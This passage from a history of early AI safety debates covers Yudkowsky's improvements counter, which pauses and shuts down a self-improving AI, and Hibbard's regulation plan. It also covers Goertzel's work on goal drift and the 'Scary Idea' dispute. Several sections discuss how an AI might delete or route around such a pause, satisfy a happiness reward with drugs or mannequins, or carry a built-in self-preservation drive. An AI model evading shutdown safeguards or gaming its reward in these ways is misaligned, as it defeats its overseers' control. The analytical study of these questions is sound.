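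Yudkowsky's list was much more definite than anything the Serbelloni group had produced, but he didn't explain how a project would tell that its AI had reached a stage. An AI might work out that its goals need protecting without showing any outward sign. This hardly matters for the first feature, which he thought programmers could add to any existing AI with explicitly written goals. A project could include it from the start and not watch for the ability. For the later features, a project would have needed tests that didn't exist.

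The abilities in the table also differ from the two factors that make a hard takeoff possible. A system with a lot of computing power and skill at rewriting code might take off while it was still in the first row, even if its programmers followed the one-step rule exactly, so Yudkowsky wanted a backup for that case.

### The improvements counter

Yudkowsky called the backup a controlled ascent, in which an AI that could begin a hard takeoff waits while its programmers catch up on safety. An advanced AI would have to understand why it should wait. He also described how a few lines of ordinary code could make a primitive AI wait.

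The code counts each time the system improves itself, whether by creating or refining a heuristic, adjusting a setting or making a discovery. In the simplest version, the system calls its programmers, saves its work and shuts down if it makes 50,000 improvements within 24 hours, compared with 1,000 on a normal day. Yudkowsky preferred a version that counts only improvements nobody has reviewed. The programmers press a button to confirm that the system still looked all right half an hour ago, which removes all improvements up to that point from the count. If they press it every evening, the counter should never interrupt normal work. If they are watching the system make 10,000 improvements an hour and see no problem, they can keep pressing the button and let it run.

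If nobody presses the button, the counter alerts the programmers at 10,000 unreviewed improvements. At 50,000 it stops the system from pursuing further self-improvement but leaves it running. If the count still reaches 51,000, perhaps because some learning happens automatically, the system saves its work and shuts down.

The table compares a normal pace with a surge. In the surge, the system starts at its normal rate of about 42 improvements an hour, and the hourly total doubles every hour.

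| Unreviewed improvements | What happens | At the normal pace | In the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | alert | day 10 | 7 hours 53 minutes |
| 50,000 | self-improvement pauses | day 50 | 10 hours 10 minutes |
| 51,000 | save and shut down | day 51 | 10 hours 12 minutes |

The last thousand improvements would take a full day at the normal pace, but in the surge they take about a minute and a half, too little time for the programmers to do anything useful. Even the alert gives them only 2 hours and 17 minutes before the pause. If they had pressed the button at 6 p.m. and gone home just as the surge began, the alert would come at 1:53 a.m. and the pause at 4:10 a.m. Without the pause, they would come in at 9 a.m. to a system that had made almost 1.4 million improvements overnight, nearly four years' worth at the normal rate.

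Lowering the alert threshold would give the programmers little extra warning. The count has to grow fivefold between the alert and the pause, which takes a little over two doublings. If the hourly rate doubled every ten minutes, the programmers would have less than 25 minutes, and faster doubling could shrink the warning to almost nothing. Setting the alert at 5,000 would add only one more doubling, and the alert would also go off after five ordinary days without a review.

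This is why the pause has to be automatic. It doesn't give the programmers more warning, but if it works, it gives them as many days as they need instead of two hours. Yudkowsky wanted the system to check the count after every improvement, because the count can rise a lot in an hour. In the surge above, an hourly check would find about 42,600 improvements at the end of the tenth hour, which is still under the limit, and about 85,300 an hour later.

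Yudkowsky called the counter "only a makeshift safeguard". It tracks the number of improvements, not their quality, so it would miss a takeoff that came from a few very good ones. It would also miss a system that reached general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements. The AI might delete the code, mistaking it for a bug. And once an AI could notice that something had switched off its self-improvement, it might reasonably see that as a fault to fix. He still wanted the counter in every recursively self-improving system, whatever its makers intended, because it took little effort and no new research. Even without a takeoff, it would keep a system from changing beyond recognition overnight with nobody there.

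For more capable systems, Yudkowsky proposed giving the AI the same limits as goals. Normally it would value further growth because growth should make it better at helping people. But growth without outside guidance might make it worse at this, so each unreviewed improvement past 50,000 would count slightly against the AI's aims, and each one past 51,000 would count heavily. The AI would keep the improvements it had already made. If the goals failed, ordinary code would still shut it down at 51,050. Yudkowsky thought an AI with the first feature in the table, along with a belief that it could be mistaken, could understand why it should slow down. A project could therefore have a working pause before finishing the harder features.

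Yudkowsky thought, however, that no sensible goal system could justify a permanent pause. He also expected that a rising AI would eventually be able to predict everything its programmers would tell it, so telling it would add no information. The programmers would have to finish before then. He thought the time available would also depend on how the public reacted, and he feared a worldwide panic. If a project entered a hard takeoff, he wanted it to call an adviser whom the Institute hoped to employ, and the adviser to tell nobody else, "including me". Secrecy might prevent a panic, but it would also leave the most important decision about the pause to a few people who badly wanted their project to succeed.

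Other researchers have since argued more broadly that self-improvement should go no faster than humans can review it. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, recommended that early self-improvement go slowly and with plenty of human involvement. Self-improvement is now an active goal of mainstream research. Weston and Foerster (2025), who work at Meta, call it "fraught with danger" in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* and would rather build AI that does research with people. But improvements are harder to count now than they were in Eurisko. Eurisko's heuristics were separate items, whereas training a neural network adjusts huge numbers of values at once, and nobody could say which of those adjustments count as one improvement.

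### The Guidelines and what came of them

The *SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* were meant to turn the long document into recommendations for other projects to follow, including design features that might become necessary "in the near future". Some of their content survives in Hibbard (2003), *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, discussed four recommendations about how an AI should learn its main goal. They covered changes to that goal, the programmers' intentions, mistakes, and which influences on the goal were valid or good. One required the AI to model the process that had led to its creation, which is the third feature in the table of abilities.

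Hibbard objected that the Guidelines didn't rigorously define words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken", and left their meaning to the programmers or to the AI itself. A wealthy organisation could therefore define them to suit its own interests and still claim to comply. Yudkowsky left them open because the design was meant to let an AI correct its programmers' errors, and a fixed definition might preserve those errors. That is a fair answer for a team that wants its AI to be safe and needs to know how, but it doesn't help an outsider judge whether a team has done the safety work. Hibbard was thinking of the outsider and wanted governments to regulate AI, while Yudkowsky expected any rules from Congress to be unworkable.

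No AI project seems to have announced that it was adopting the Guidelines. The nearest case is Ben Goertzel, an AI developer whose praise for *Creating Friendly AI* appears at the front of the document. In March 2002 he posted a rough draft about the goals of his planned system, Novamente. *Novamente goal system* describes a goal called MaximizeFriendliness as very close to Yudkowsky's idea. Goertzel borrowed and discussed the concept, but this fell well short of building safety features on Yudkowsky's schedule.

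Yudkowsky and Goertzel disagreed about how quickly AI would become more intelligent. In *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, a mailing-list post from around October 2000, Yudkowsky wrote that Goertzel seemed to expect a slow rise within a human economy. He hoped either to change Goertzel's mind or to get him to agree that it made sense to "overdesign" for a much faster rise. The second request was more promising, because someone who thinks a hard takeoff unlikely can still accept a precaution that takes little work. The improvements counter was such a precaution, but the full set of structural features required more work, and a developer who expected years of notice had good reason to leave most of them until later.

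Yudkowsky addressed the commercial rules to companies that seriously believed they might build superhuman AI, and there were very few of those in 2001. He designed his features for systems with explicitly written goals, but the field was about to move towards neural networks, which have no list of goals for a programmer to mark as uncertain. Detailed work on the features therefore risked not applying to later systems, as did any technical safeguard that McCarthy's generation might have designed in 1972.

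In a later message, probably from 2006, Yudkowsky announced a new introduction to Friendly AI and asked anyone linking to *Creating Friendly AI* to link to the new introduction instead.

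## Bill Hibbard's 2003 case for regulation, and when it should begin

Hibbard's critique made four points. He argued first that the Institute had ignored politics, and his complaint that the Guidelines left their key words undefined came second. He posted the critique on 9 May 2003 to two mailing lists, SL4 and the AGI list. SL4 was a moderated list for advanced discussion of superintelligent AI and risks to human survival, and Goertzel had started the AGI list to discuss artificial general intelligence. Over the next three weeks, the argument moved from whether governments should regulate AI to when they should begin and what the rule should say.

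Hibbard thought the Institute was trusting the good intentions of programmers, who wouldn't be the people in charge. He expected individual researchers to have the breakthrough ideas, and many of them would want their AI to serve everyone. But wealthy organisations would get the ideas by reading published work, hiring the researchers or buying the results. A government might seize the research and forbid publication, as had happened with cryptography in the 1970s. The most powerful AI would then run on an organisation's $5 billion computer instead of a researcher's $5,000 one, and it would have its owner's values, which meant profit for a corporation and political or military power for a government.

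Hibbard wanted a strong public movement to push governments to regulate AI much as they regulate cars, household chemicals and pollution, with an agency to monitor development and enforce the rules. Since he also distrusted governments as owners of AI, his plan relies heavily on voters keeping control of them. He was right about ownership, since large companies now build the most capable systems and the researchers who work on them don't have the final say.

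### The Institute's case against regulation

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2001) had argued that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were also the most likely to get safety right. He expected Congress or a committee to enforce whatever sounded plausible, and he thought the most plausible-sounding rules were bad. Every compulsory feature he had heard proposed was supposed to be "unbreakable" or "nonremovable". Lawmakers who thought this way would probably treat an AI's ability to question its own goals as a loophole and close it, although his design depended on that ability.

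Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could check compliance. An inspector might be able to confirm that an AI had certain structural features, but not that its programmers had been honest with themselves when they explained their moral reasons to it. He compared such a law to one requiring code to be modular, or divided into self-contained parts. A programmer who doesn't understand modularity will write code that looks modular but probably isn't. Yudkowsky preferred informal pressure from people who were free to judge how well a project was doing.

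Yudkowsky allowed that a review board could help if there were so many leading projects that at least one was less competent than the board. He doubted that this would be worth the chaos of letting the board impose its ideas on all the others. But by his own reasoning, one careless project could destroy humanity. If ten projects are near the front and each has a 90% chance of being careful enough, there is only a 35% chance that all ten will be. Having the brightest researchers in the lead helps only if they finish first and can then stop the rest from causing a disaster.

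Yudkowsky (2003) replied to Hibbard for the Institute on 10 May in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world, and that "the problem is people doing it by accident." He argued that a company that set out to build a superhuman AI devoted to its profits wouldn't end up rich, because people who thought that way wouldn't understand AI well enough to control the result. Anyone who could reliably give an AI a chosen set of values could also give it fair ones, so there was nothing to fight over. He agreed with Hibbard that the largest computers were the most dangerous, but his reason was his earlier worry about AI built by brute force.

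Yudkowsky also admitted that he couldn't write guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researcher understood enough to have written them from scratch. This is a serious objection to regulation, but it also counts against the Institute's own Guidelines.

He then listed six assumptions he thought Hibbard was making and said he disagreed with all of them. One was that everyone's AI would improve gradually and at about the same rate. Another was that government workers could look at a design and tell whether it was safe. His own concern was a hard takeoff, and he was willing to leave AI that couldn't rapidly improve itself to "ordinary politics".

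Hibbard answered the next day that he had never called safe AI easy or ruled out rapid self-improvement. He said people already expected government workers to regulate the design and operation of nuclear plants, and that Americans who doubted the plants' safety had used the democratic process to stop new ones. The comparison shows that a public can refuse a technology it doesn't trust, but it is weaker evidence that officials can judge an AI design, since AI had no equivalent of reactor physics.

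### Takeoff speed and Hibbard's timing

In a message on 23 May, which Hibbard quoted three days later, Goertzel suggested that the two sides' underlying disagreement was about takeoff. Some people thought a hard takeoff, following a radical insight in AI design, was reasonably likely, while others expected true AI to come gradually. A soft takeoff would leave time for government regulation and careful peer review, but a hard one would not. Goertzel thought Hibbard was exploring safeguards for a soft takeoff, while much of what the Institute said was more relevant to a hard one. He expected a "semi-hard takeoff", which he didn't find very reassuring.

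Hibbard replied that the first intelligent machines could be decades away, and that it would then take years or even decades more before intelligence rose very quickly to very high levels.

Hibbard expected the first wait because no research at the time was making real progress on what he called the grounding problem. An AI program might store the fact that a horse is an animal, but it connected the word "horse" only to other words. He thought a machine couldn't reason intelligently about horses until it had connected the word to how they look, sound, smell and feel. Its reasoning and planning would also have to grow out of learning. All this would take much faster computers than AI researchers were using.

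He expected the second wait partly because hard technical problems would remain and partly because a new mind needs experience. Using intelligence well requires many fine value judgements, which people take decades to learn. A superintelligent machine might learn faster but also have more to learn, just as higher animals generally take longer to mature than lower ones.

Hibbard therefore thought regulation could wait too. He said regulating AI in 2003 would be counterproductive, because there were many experiments but nothing close to real intelligence. He thought that rules wouldn't interfere with research until some project achieved a breakthrough, and that this should reassure even people who expected the breakthrough sooner than he did.

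McCarthy had also advised waiting, but he expected researchers to understand human-level AI before they built it. Hibbard expected public fear to lead to regulation. He argued that science fiction had prepared people for the dangers, so politicians would have to act when machines began to surprise people with their intelligence. They would no more allow unregulated AI than unregulated nuclear power. He thought a ban was technically impossible, and he put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation close to 1.

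Hibbard conceded that regulation would come too late if the takeoff were too fast for governments to react. That supports Goertzel's diagnosis, but takeoff speed explains only part of the disagreement. Yudkowsky could still doubt that an inspector would recognise a safe design even if the takeoff lasted thirty years, and Hibbard could still ask whose values the first superhuman AI would have if it lasted a week.

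Hibbard (2005) later argued in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* that if the Institute built true AI first, the US government would take over the project. In May 2006, he asked in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Hibbard, 2006) whether the Institute intended to build AI before anyone else and "take over the world before governments have time to react". If not, he wanted to know how it would enforce its design without government. Anyone who expects a hard takeoff and rejects regulation needs an answer to this, because a safe design protects people only if nobody else builds an unsafe one.

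### The draft regulation

Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific regulation, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe outcome. He said no advocate of regulation had yet managed this. Hibbard answered on 29 May, after warning that he had no practical experience of regulation or law enforcement and that professionals would need to refine his ideas.

Hibbard's rule covered any machine that learns, meaning that its responses to inputs change over time, and that can carry out at least *N* mathematical operations per second. He guessed that *N* might be 10<sup>15</sup>, low enough that machines below the limit would not be much more intelligent than people. A machine covered by the rule must start with human happiness as its only reinforcement value, which is what its learning rewards. Experts in human behaviour would train a separate program to recognise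 happiness from faces, voices and body language. Projects with harmless learning programs above the limit could apply for exemptions, and inspectors would check how they used those programs.

He described a strict and a less strict way to enforce the rule:

- In the strict version, only a government project, modelled on the Manhattan Project, could develop learning machines above the limit. It could include private contractors and several competing designs.
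- In the less strict version, the government could also license outside projects. Inspectors would work inside their design teams, and the designers would have to convince them that the design complied.

Under both versions, the National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee a review of every design. The authorities would look for illegal projects by watching for large computers and expert designers and by recruiting informers. Powerful chips could contain a device that shut them down if someone linked too many of them together without an inspection certificate. Treaties would ban military use of learning machines above the limit and set up international inspection. Hibbard thought this would be necessary only until superintelligent, and hopefully safe, machines took over the problem.

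Requiring designers to prove that their design is safe partly answers Yudkowsky's point that nobody could verify safety in court, because a project without that proof doesn't get a licence. But if Yudkowsky was right that such proof was impossible, the less strict version would amount to a ban on every honest applicant. He had warned in 2001 that outlawing AI research would probably leave the lead to a fringe group or rogue state. Hibbard thought having to hide computers and staff would slow such groups down, while a government project could have far more resources.

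Yudkowsky instead attacked the required goal. He wrote, in a passage Hibbard quoted on 30 May, that an AI rewarded for signs of happiness could satisfy its goal with a euphoric drug, or by replacing people with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He argued that the AI would appear to work until it was powerful enough to replace people. Hibbard replied that an intelligent machine would learn that human happiness involves family life, freedom, meaningful work and friends, and would act on that understanding.

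Yudkowsky had the stronger argument in this exchange. A machine may understand what people mean by happiness and still pursue the smiles it is rewarded for. Inspectors who watched it behave well while it was weak wouldn't find this fault, which the law would have required designers to build in. Yudkowsky saw the proposal as an example of why he distrusted Congress, which he thought couldn't understand how little it knew. But his objection is to the goal, and a government could keep Hibbard's licences, inspectors and chip controls while requiring something else of the designers.

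Hibbard acknowledged that surprises could upset the plan. A new technology might let anyone with $100 million build computers capable of 10<sup>30</sup> operations per second. Goertzel's Novamente might reach human-level intelligence with only 10<sup>11</sup>, one ten-thousandth of the proposed limit, so the rule wouldn't apply to it. Or Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hire brilliant designers to build an unsafe AI in a remote part of Kazakhstan. No plan could cover every contingency, Hibbard wrote, so governments would have to adapt.

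### Who would recognise the breakthrough

Hibbard's plan has two thresholds. A breakthrough would create the political will to regulate, and a computing limit would determine which machines the law covered.

The breakthrough is hard to recognise from Hibbard's account of what machines lacked. Someone watching for machines that connected words to sight, sound and touch would have been watching the wrong systems when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, because the language model behind it had learned from text. Public surprise was a better signal, and it came about two decades after Hibbard said real machine intelligence was decades away. But people can be surprised by a system and still disagree about whether it is intelligent. If governments set up no agency until after the breakthrough, developers will know about it first and may prefer to keep it quiet. Hibbard expected whistleblowers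 to make secrecy difficult in an open society.

Legislation also takes time. California enacted its law on advanced AI, SB 53, in September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT appeared. The law mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Hibbard's scheme would also need licences, trained inspectors, redesigned chips and treaties. If that took six years, the scheme would be ready in time for the decades-long rise he thought possible, but a two-year rise would end four years before it was ready.

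The computing limit avoids some of this delay, because lawmakers can pass it before anyone agrees that a breakthrough has happened. In 2003 it would have stopped almost nothing, because the kind of facility where Hibbard expected machine intelligence to appear first ran at 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second, one twenty-fifth of the limit. But if computing power doubles every two years, such a facility would pass the limit in a little over nine years, and the limit would then start to apply to ordinary machines. A single data-centre chip can now do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at the low precision that developers use to train neural networks.

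Current laws use the total operations needed to train a model as a threshold, instead of the computer's speed. SB 53 applies above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which would take a machine running at Hibbard's limit about 3,200 years. According to the National Law Review, the law's heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that New York's act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same two triggers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Regulators can measure all of these without deciding whether a machine is intelligent, but a small developer with a more efficient method could still build a dangerous system that falls below all these thresholds, much as Hibbard imagined with Novamente.

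## Ben Goertzel's Novamente and OpenCog projects, 2002 to 2012

Hibbard cited Novamente, the AI that Ben Goertzel was building, as an example of a system that might stay below his computing limit. Goertzel had read the Singularity Institute's safety advice about as closely as any developer did. He praised *Creating Friendly AI*, wrote that he couldn't do justice to "the breadth and depth" of Yudkowsky's thinking, and called the worry behind it very reasonable. Over the next ten years he continued to build AI while accepting the Institute's money and arguing with its staff.

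### A goal that drifts

Goertzel drafted *Novamente goal system* in March 2002 after a request from Yudkowsky, who wanted Friendliness at the top of an AI's goals, with every other goal serving it. Novamente had no such ranking built in. It stored ideas and goals as nodes in a network, and a goal with more activation had more influence on what the system did. The draft explains how programmers could imitate the ranking by constantly feeding activation to the node for maximising Friendliness and encouraging the system to form links that made its other goals subgoals of that one.

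Goertzel doubted that the goal would last. A system rewriting itself to become friendlier might make a small error that leaves it slightly worse at judging what is friendly, and it would then use that worse judgement to guide its next rewrite. If each rewrite keeps 99.9% of the accuracy of the one before, 37% of the original accuracy is left after 1,000 rewrites and less than 1% after 5,000. Goertzel thought an error of this kind was almost inevitable at some point. He understood Yudkowsky to believe that an AI skilled enough to rewrite itself would make too few errors for its goal to degenerate.

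The programmers could add a second goal of never letting the concept of Friendliness change. Goertzel thought this would be very hard to enforce, because every concept in the system got its meaning from its links to all the others. Even if the Friendliness node always looked the same, its meaning would shift as the system changed concepts such as harm or consent.

He therefore suggested that the system might need continual contact with friendly people. Humans who often deal with one another tend to keep the same definitions, which he considered a key part of culture, and an AI living among them might do the same. He added that nobody could show this would work.

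The approach could work only if people corrected the system's errors about as fast as it made them. Suppose its idea of Friendliness drifts from the original by 1 point a day on a 100-point scale, and each day's conversation closes a fifth of the gap. The gap settles at 4 points. If the system starts to change ten times as fast but the conversations don't speed up, the gap settles at 40. At twenty-five times the speed, it reaches 100, and nothing of the original idea is left. Yudkowsky's design also relied on people's corrections, and he too expected the programmers to fall behind eventually.

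Goertzel (2002) went further in an essay that May. He believed that minds tend to organise themselves with the most abstract ideas at the top, and that being good to humans was too specific to stay there in an AI that kept changing itself. He preferred to put values that programmers could define mathematically at the top: creating new patterns, knowing a diverse set of them, and preserving old ones that had proved useful. Teachers would then train the system to value life and happiness by raising its "pleasure" signal when it was among happy people. This training method is close to McCarthy's reward button and has the same weakness.

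The essay reports that, in experiments, early prototypes built by Goertzel's team needed a built-in goal of self-preservation. Goertzel had thought that an AI could in theory do without one, because it would look after itself in order to do good. In practice, the prototypes had to treat using up all the available memory as bad immediately, without first working out that it would be bad for the universe in the long run. LeCun's assurance that engineers would have to build in such a drive is less comforting if they find that an AI needs one.

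### Forecasts and funding

In the same essay, Goertzel wrote that current trends pointed to a technological Singularity, a time when technology changes too fast for an individual human mind to follow, around 2040 to 2060. He soon became more hopeful. The title of his 2006 talk, *Ten Years to a Positive Singularity*, implied a date of 2016, if people really tried. In 2009 he spoke of having seven years left, which implied the same date.

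The year passed without human-level AI or a Singularity. The condition makes the forecast hard to call simply wrong, since Goertzel never had the money or staff he thought the job required. It also makes the forecast less useful for planning, because anyone deciding when to start safety work needs to know how likely the effort is as well as how long it would take.

In 2008, the Singularity Institute and Goertzel's company, Novamente LLC, paid to start OpenCog, an open-source AGI project based on code from Novamente. Goertzel took the title of director of research at the Institute, though OpenCog was the only research he directed there. The Institute later changed its leadership and decided that OpenCog was outside its focus. Goertzel gave up the title but stayed on as an adviser.

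By January 2012 Goertzel judged that his team had implemented perhaps half of the OpenCog design. Its agents were characters in virtual worlds, and Goertzel and Pitt described their top-level goals as demands for things like energy, certainty and company. The team hadn't chosen these goals to promote Friendliness. That was reasonable for a game character, but it meant the Friendliness goal was still left to a later version ten years after Goertzel's draft.

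### The "Scary Idea"

When Goertzel blogged about OpenCog in 2010, readers influenced by the Singularity Institute told him they hoped he would fail, because success would kill everybody. One compared going ahead without being certain of safety to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel (2010) answered in October with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, a blog post that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies also published.

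The Scary Idea, as he worded it, is that progress towards advanced AGI without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI" is highly likely to end the human race against its will. He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity. He rejected the claim that it probably would, and he complained that nobody at the Institute had set out a clear argument for it. So he built one himself from four premises:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
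- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would quickly move away from them.
- Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
- A hard takeoff will very probably end badly for humans unless it starts from a provably Friendly design.

Goertzel found the claim about random minds plausible but irrelevant. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), he told Luke Muehlhauser, who was by then running the Institute, that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give a roughly human-like mind a friendly-looking set of goals, raise it in a caring way and bring it into society. In the 2010 essay, he had also wondered whether enough intelligence brings some sense of connection with other beings.

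Readers discussing the essay on LessWrong disputed both points. One wrote that intelligence and empathy may go together in animals because evolution produced both, and that nobody was building AI by natural selection. Another found it hard to believe that researchers would unintentionally keep an AI within the safe part of the range of possible minds. Goertzel was right that the odds for a random mind are a poor guide to those for a designed one, but a designer's good intentions narrow the range only as far as the designer knows how to carry them out.

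Goertzel denied that human values are fragile, arguing that they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. A LessWrong reader replied that those changes took generations, while an AGI might remake the world in weeks. The reader compared human values to a mountain, which withstands weather but wouldn't survive falling into the sun. Another reader thought Goertzel had misstated the worry, because the main difficulty is getting even roughly human values into a machine at all.

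Goertzel's earlier work also counts against him, because it supported most of the premise he was now rejecting. In 2002 he thought it extremely likely that self-modification would defeat Yudkowsky's plan for a lasting Friendliness goal, and he explained how small errors could add up.

Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but couldn't put odds on it. He thought it very unlikely before some AGI had "very obviously demonstrated general intelligence at the level of a highly intelligent human", and he expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual. One reader replied that warning would not by itself protect anyone, since a Manhattan Project scientist in Hiroshima would have understood the bomb better than anyone else there and been no safer.

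Goertzel said he had no strong sense of how likely the different outcomes of a takeoff were if the AGI was apparently but not provably friendly. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Muehlhauser replied that an intelligent system plans how to reach its final goals rather than just following fixed rules. If its designers add rules to restrain it, he argued, a superhuman system will see that it could do better by finding a way round the rules. He also argued that its final goals will almost certainly differ from people's, because people want many things and are confused about what they are. His example was a machine whose only goal is to solve the Riemann hypothesis, which would do so by whatever means were necessary.

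Goertzel doubted that a superintelligence could exist with a goal as stupid as endlessly calculating pi. He thought that intelligence and goals depend on each other in practice, so a real superintelligence would drift away from such a goal. He said that describing a superhuman mind as an optimiser was like a dog describing a person as an "eating and mating power". A reader pointed out that plenty of people happily spend their lives on pi. Even if Goertzel was right, a mind that outgrows the goal of calculating pi might also outgrow the goal of looking after people, and he had given no reason to expect it to drift towards human interests.

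Muehlhauser conceded that the Scary Idea was a common view at the Institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. Goertzel conceded that his confidence in OpenCog was also an intuition. He could fully defend only the claim that a finished OpenCog might plausibly reach human level and might turn out benevolent if people raised it properly.

Both sides rely on intuition, so much depends on who has to prove their case. Goertzel observed that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, while stopping someone else's takes an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. This is a fair description of how democracies work, but the usual freedom to try things rests on the assumption that most of the harm from failure falls on the people who try, and here it would fall on everyone.

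Goertzel had a stronger point about the word "likely". If the chance of a hard takeoff is 30%, and an AGI without a safety proof would then destroy humanity half the time, the risk is 15%. That is well short of "highly likely", so his argument holds as he framed it, but 15% is still a far higher risk than people accept from any other technology.

Goertzel answered "better safe than sorry" by arguing that delay kills people too, because advanced AGI would cure diseases. One LessWrong reader put worldwide deaths at 150,000 a day, or about 55 million a year. If AGI would prevent all of them, a year's delay causes as many expected deaths as a 0.8% chance of killing the 6.9 billion people alive in 2010. A year spent on safety would therefore be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points, or by far less if future generations count. The disagreement is then about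 how much a year of safety work can achieve before AGI exists, and Goertzel thought it could achieve very little.

### Learning from weak AGI

He thought so because any proof that a machine is safe depends on current physics, which scientists may revise, and because "Friendliness" is too vague to state as a mathematical goal. He also suspected that any system clever enough to matter, running on affordable hardware, would be partly unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might provably keep its original goals, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

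Some readers concluded the opposite, that nobody should build an AGI if nobody can prove it safe. Others pointed out that there are many options between a full proof and hoping for the best. One thought that too little rigour would ensure disaster, but that a project with too much would be sure to finish behind a less careful one.

The essay instead proposes that researchers first build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video-game characters and robot butlers. They would study how these systems behave ethically as well as how they think, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide together what to do next. It might go ahead with a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny", a machine of at least human intelligence that would watch over the world and prevent anyone from building something more dangerous.

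The closest thing to a capability threshold in this plan is the level of a highly intelligent human, at which Goertzel thought a hard takeoff would become a real possibility. He saw little danger from the machines themselves below that level, though he worried a good deal about "nasty humans" misusing them. Under the plan, the decision about a superhuman AI should be made before machines pass that level.

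This threshold is late because it marks the point where the danger starts. If agreeing on a pause takes two years, people would have to begin two years before any system reaches that level, and Goertzel didn't say what systems would look like then. The words "very obviously" make the threshold even later, since people may argue for a long time about whether a system has met it. He was counting on gradual progress to give people advance warning.

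Critics on LessWrong doubted that even the experiments were safe. Programmers normally find mistakes by running a program, but running one that might begin a takeoff could itself cause a disaster. One critic thought it would be all right to test the parts separately but not the whole system. Another reader suggested letting the AI design improvements to itself but requiring it to hand the code to its researchers, who would decide whether to run it. This reader didn't think a takeoff was possible until an AI was well past the best human minds. The reader also thought that a project working this way with a year's lead would be safer than one that built nothing until it had a proof, because the first project was more likely to stay ahead.

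Goertzel's method has another problem if Muehlhauser was right about planning. A weak system may obey its rules because it can't think of a way round them, so its good behaviour is little evidence of how a stronger one would behave. Experiments are more informative when they find a fault, such as a goal that drifts during self-modification, because a fault in a simple system is a reason to look for it in complex ones. Even so, most technical work on AI safety now consists of experiments on existing systems, as Goertzel advocated, although these are neural networks that large companies have trained and not artificial toddlers.

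### Slow improvement and the "AGI Sputnik" moment

Goertzel and Pitt's 2012 paper "Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness" proposes ways to make AGI more likely to be friendly, since they thought a guarantee was unlikely to be possible. Several of the nine methods concern the timing of AGI development.

They proposed to keep early self-improvement slow by giving the AGI a strong built-in wish to consult people and other AGIs before changing itself, so that it would not improve itself in isolation. They noted that this is almost the opposite of "AI boxing", in which developers confine a system and limit its contact with the world. The proposal also adds a way to slow self-improvement to the 2002 idea of continual human contact, which had none. In the example of the 100-point scale, holding the system to its original pace keeps the gap at 4 points.

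But the brake is one of the AGI's goals, so it can drift like any other. Yudkowsky's improvements counter was crude, but at least in a primitive system it would work whether or not slowing down was one of the AI's goals. Goertzel and Pitt also considered a community of AGIs that would correct any member whose ethics went wrong, but they admitted that this offers no protection if one member has a hard takeoff and outpaces the rest.

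They advised building AGI sooner because they expected computers and programming tools to keep improving, so that the same ideas would lead to faster and less controllable development later. Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 that better hardware makes a takeoff faster. Suppose a project would take twenty years if it started in 2012 but only five if it started in 2032. Starting in 2012 would give researchers fifteen more years to observe weak systems, but AGI would arrive in 2032 instead of 2037. The earlier start is better if people learn about safety mainly from the systems, but worse if they learn mainly from theory.

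The paper also explains why Goertzel and Pitt didn't expect governments to slow AGI development. They defined an "AGI Sputnik" moment as an achievement that makes useful human-level AGI look possible in the short to medium term to the public and policymakers. Before that moment, they argued, a ban would fail because nobody could write a rule that separates AGI research from ordinary, profitable AI. A workshop of a dozen AGI experts had tried to devise tests for progress towards human-level AGI without reaching a definite conclusion. After the moment, some countries might ban the research, but others would continue for the benefits, and development would move faster than the negotiations. Goertzel and Pitt did allow that governments might have time to agree on treaties if progress stalled after the Sputnik moment.

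ChatGPT's release fits their definition fairly well, and no major country has banned AGI research since. They were less accurate about what governments could do short of a ban, since the computing thresholds in the EU and California don't require anyone to tell AGI from other AI.

This pessimism about governments weakens Goertzel's own plan. His essay relies on humanity deciding together whether to go ahead, pause or build a Nanny, but two years later he and Pitt argued that humanity probably couldn't carry out a pause. Open-source code makes the problem worse, since anyone who disagreed with the decision could copy the project and continue. Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged that malicious groups might do this, but thought secrecy wouldn't reliably keep the technology from them either.

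The Nanny was the only option that didn't depend on agreement between governments, but they conceded that it was unclear how such a machine could come to power ethically. Muehlhauser doubted that it would stay a Nanny, because he expected any advanced AI to try to improve itself. In his view, its builders would first have to work out how to keep its goals stable, which is the problem the Nanny was supposed to give people time to work on.

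Goertzel has kept both his optimism and his disagreement with Yudkowsky. In 2024 he forecast that human-level AGI would arrive between 2027 and 2032. When Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, he replied with the essay *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*. He was still developing Hyperon, a successor to OpenCog, and still wanted AGI to come from open, decentralised projects instead of a few large companies.

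## Eliezer Yudkowsky and Shane Legg on whether to stop or build

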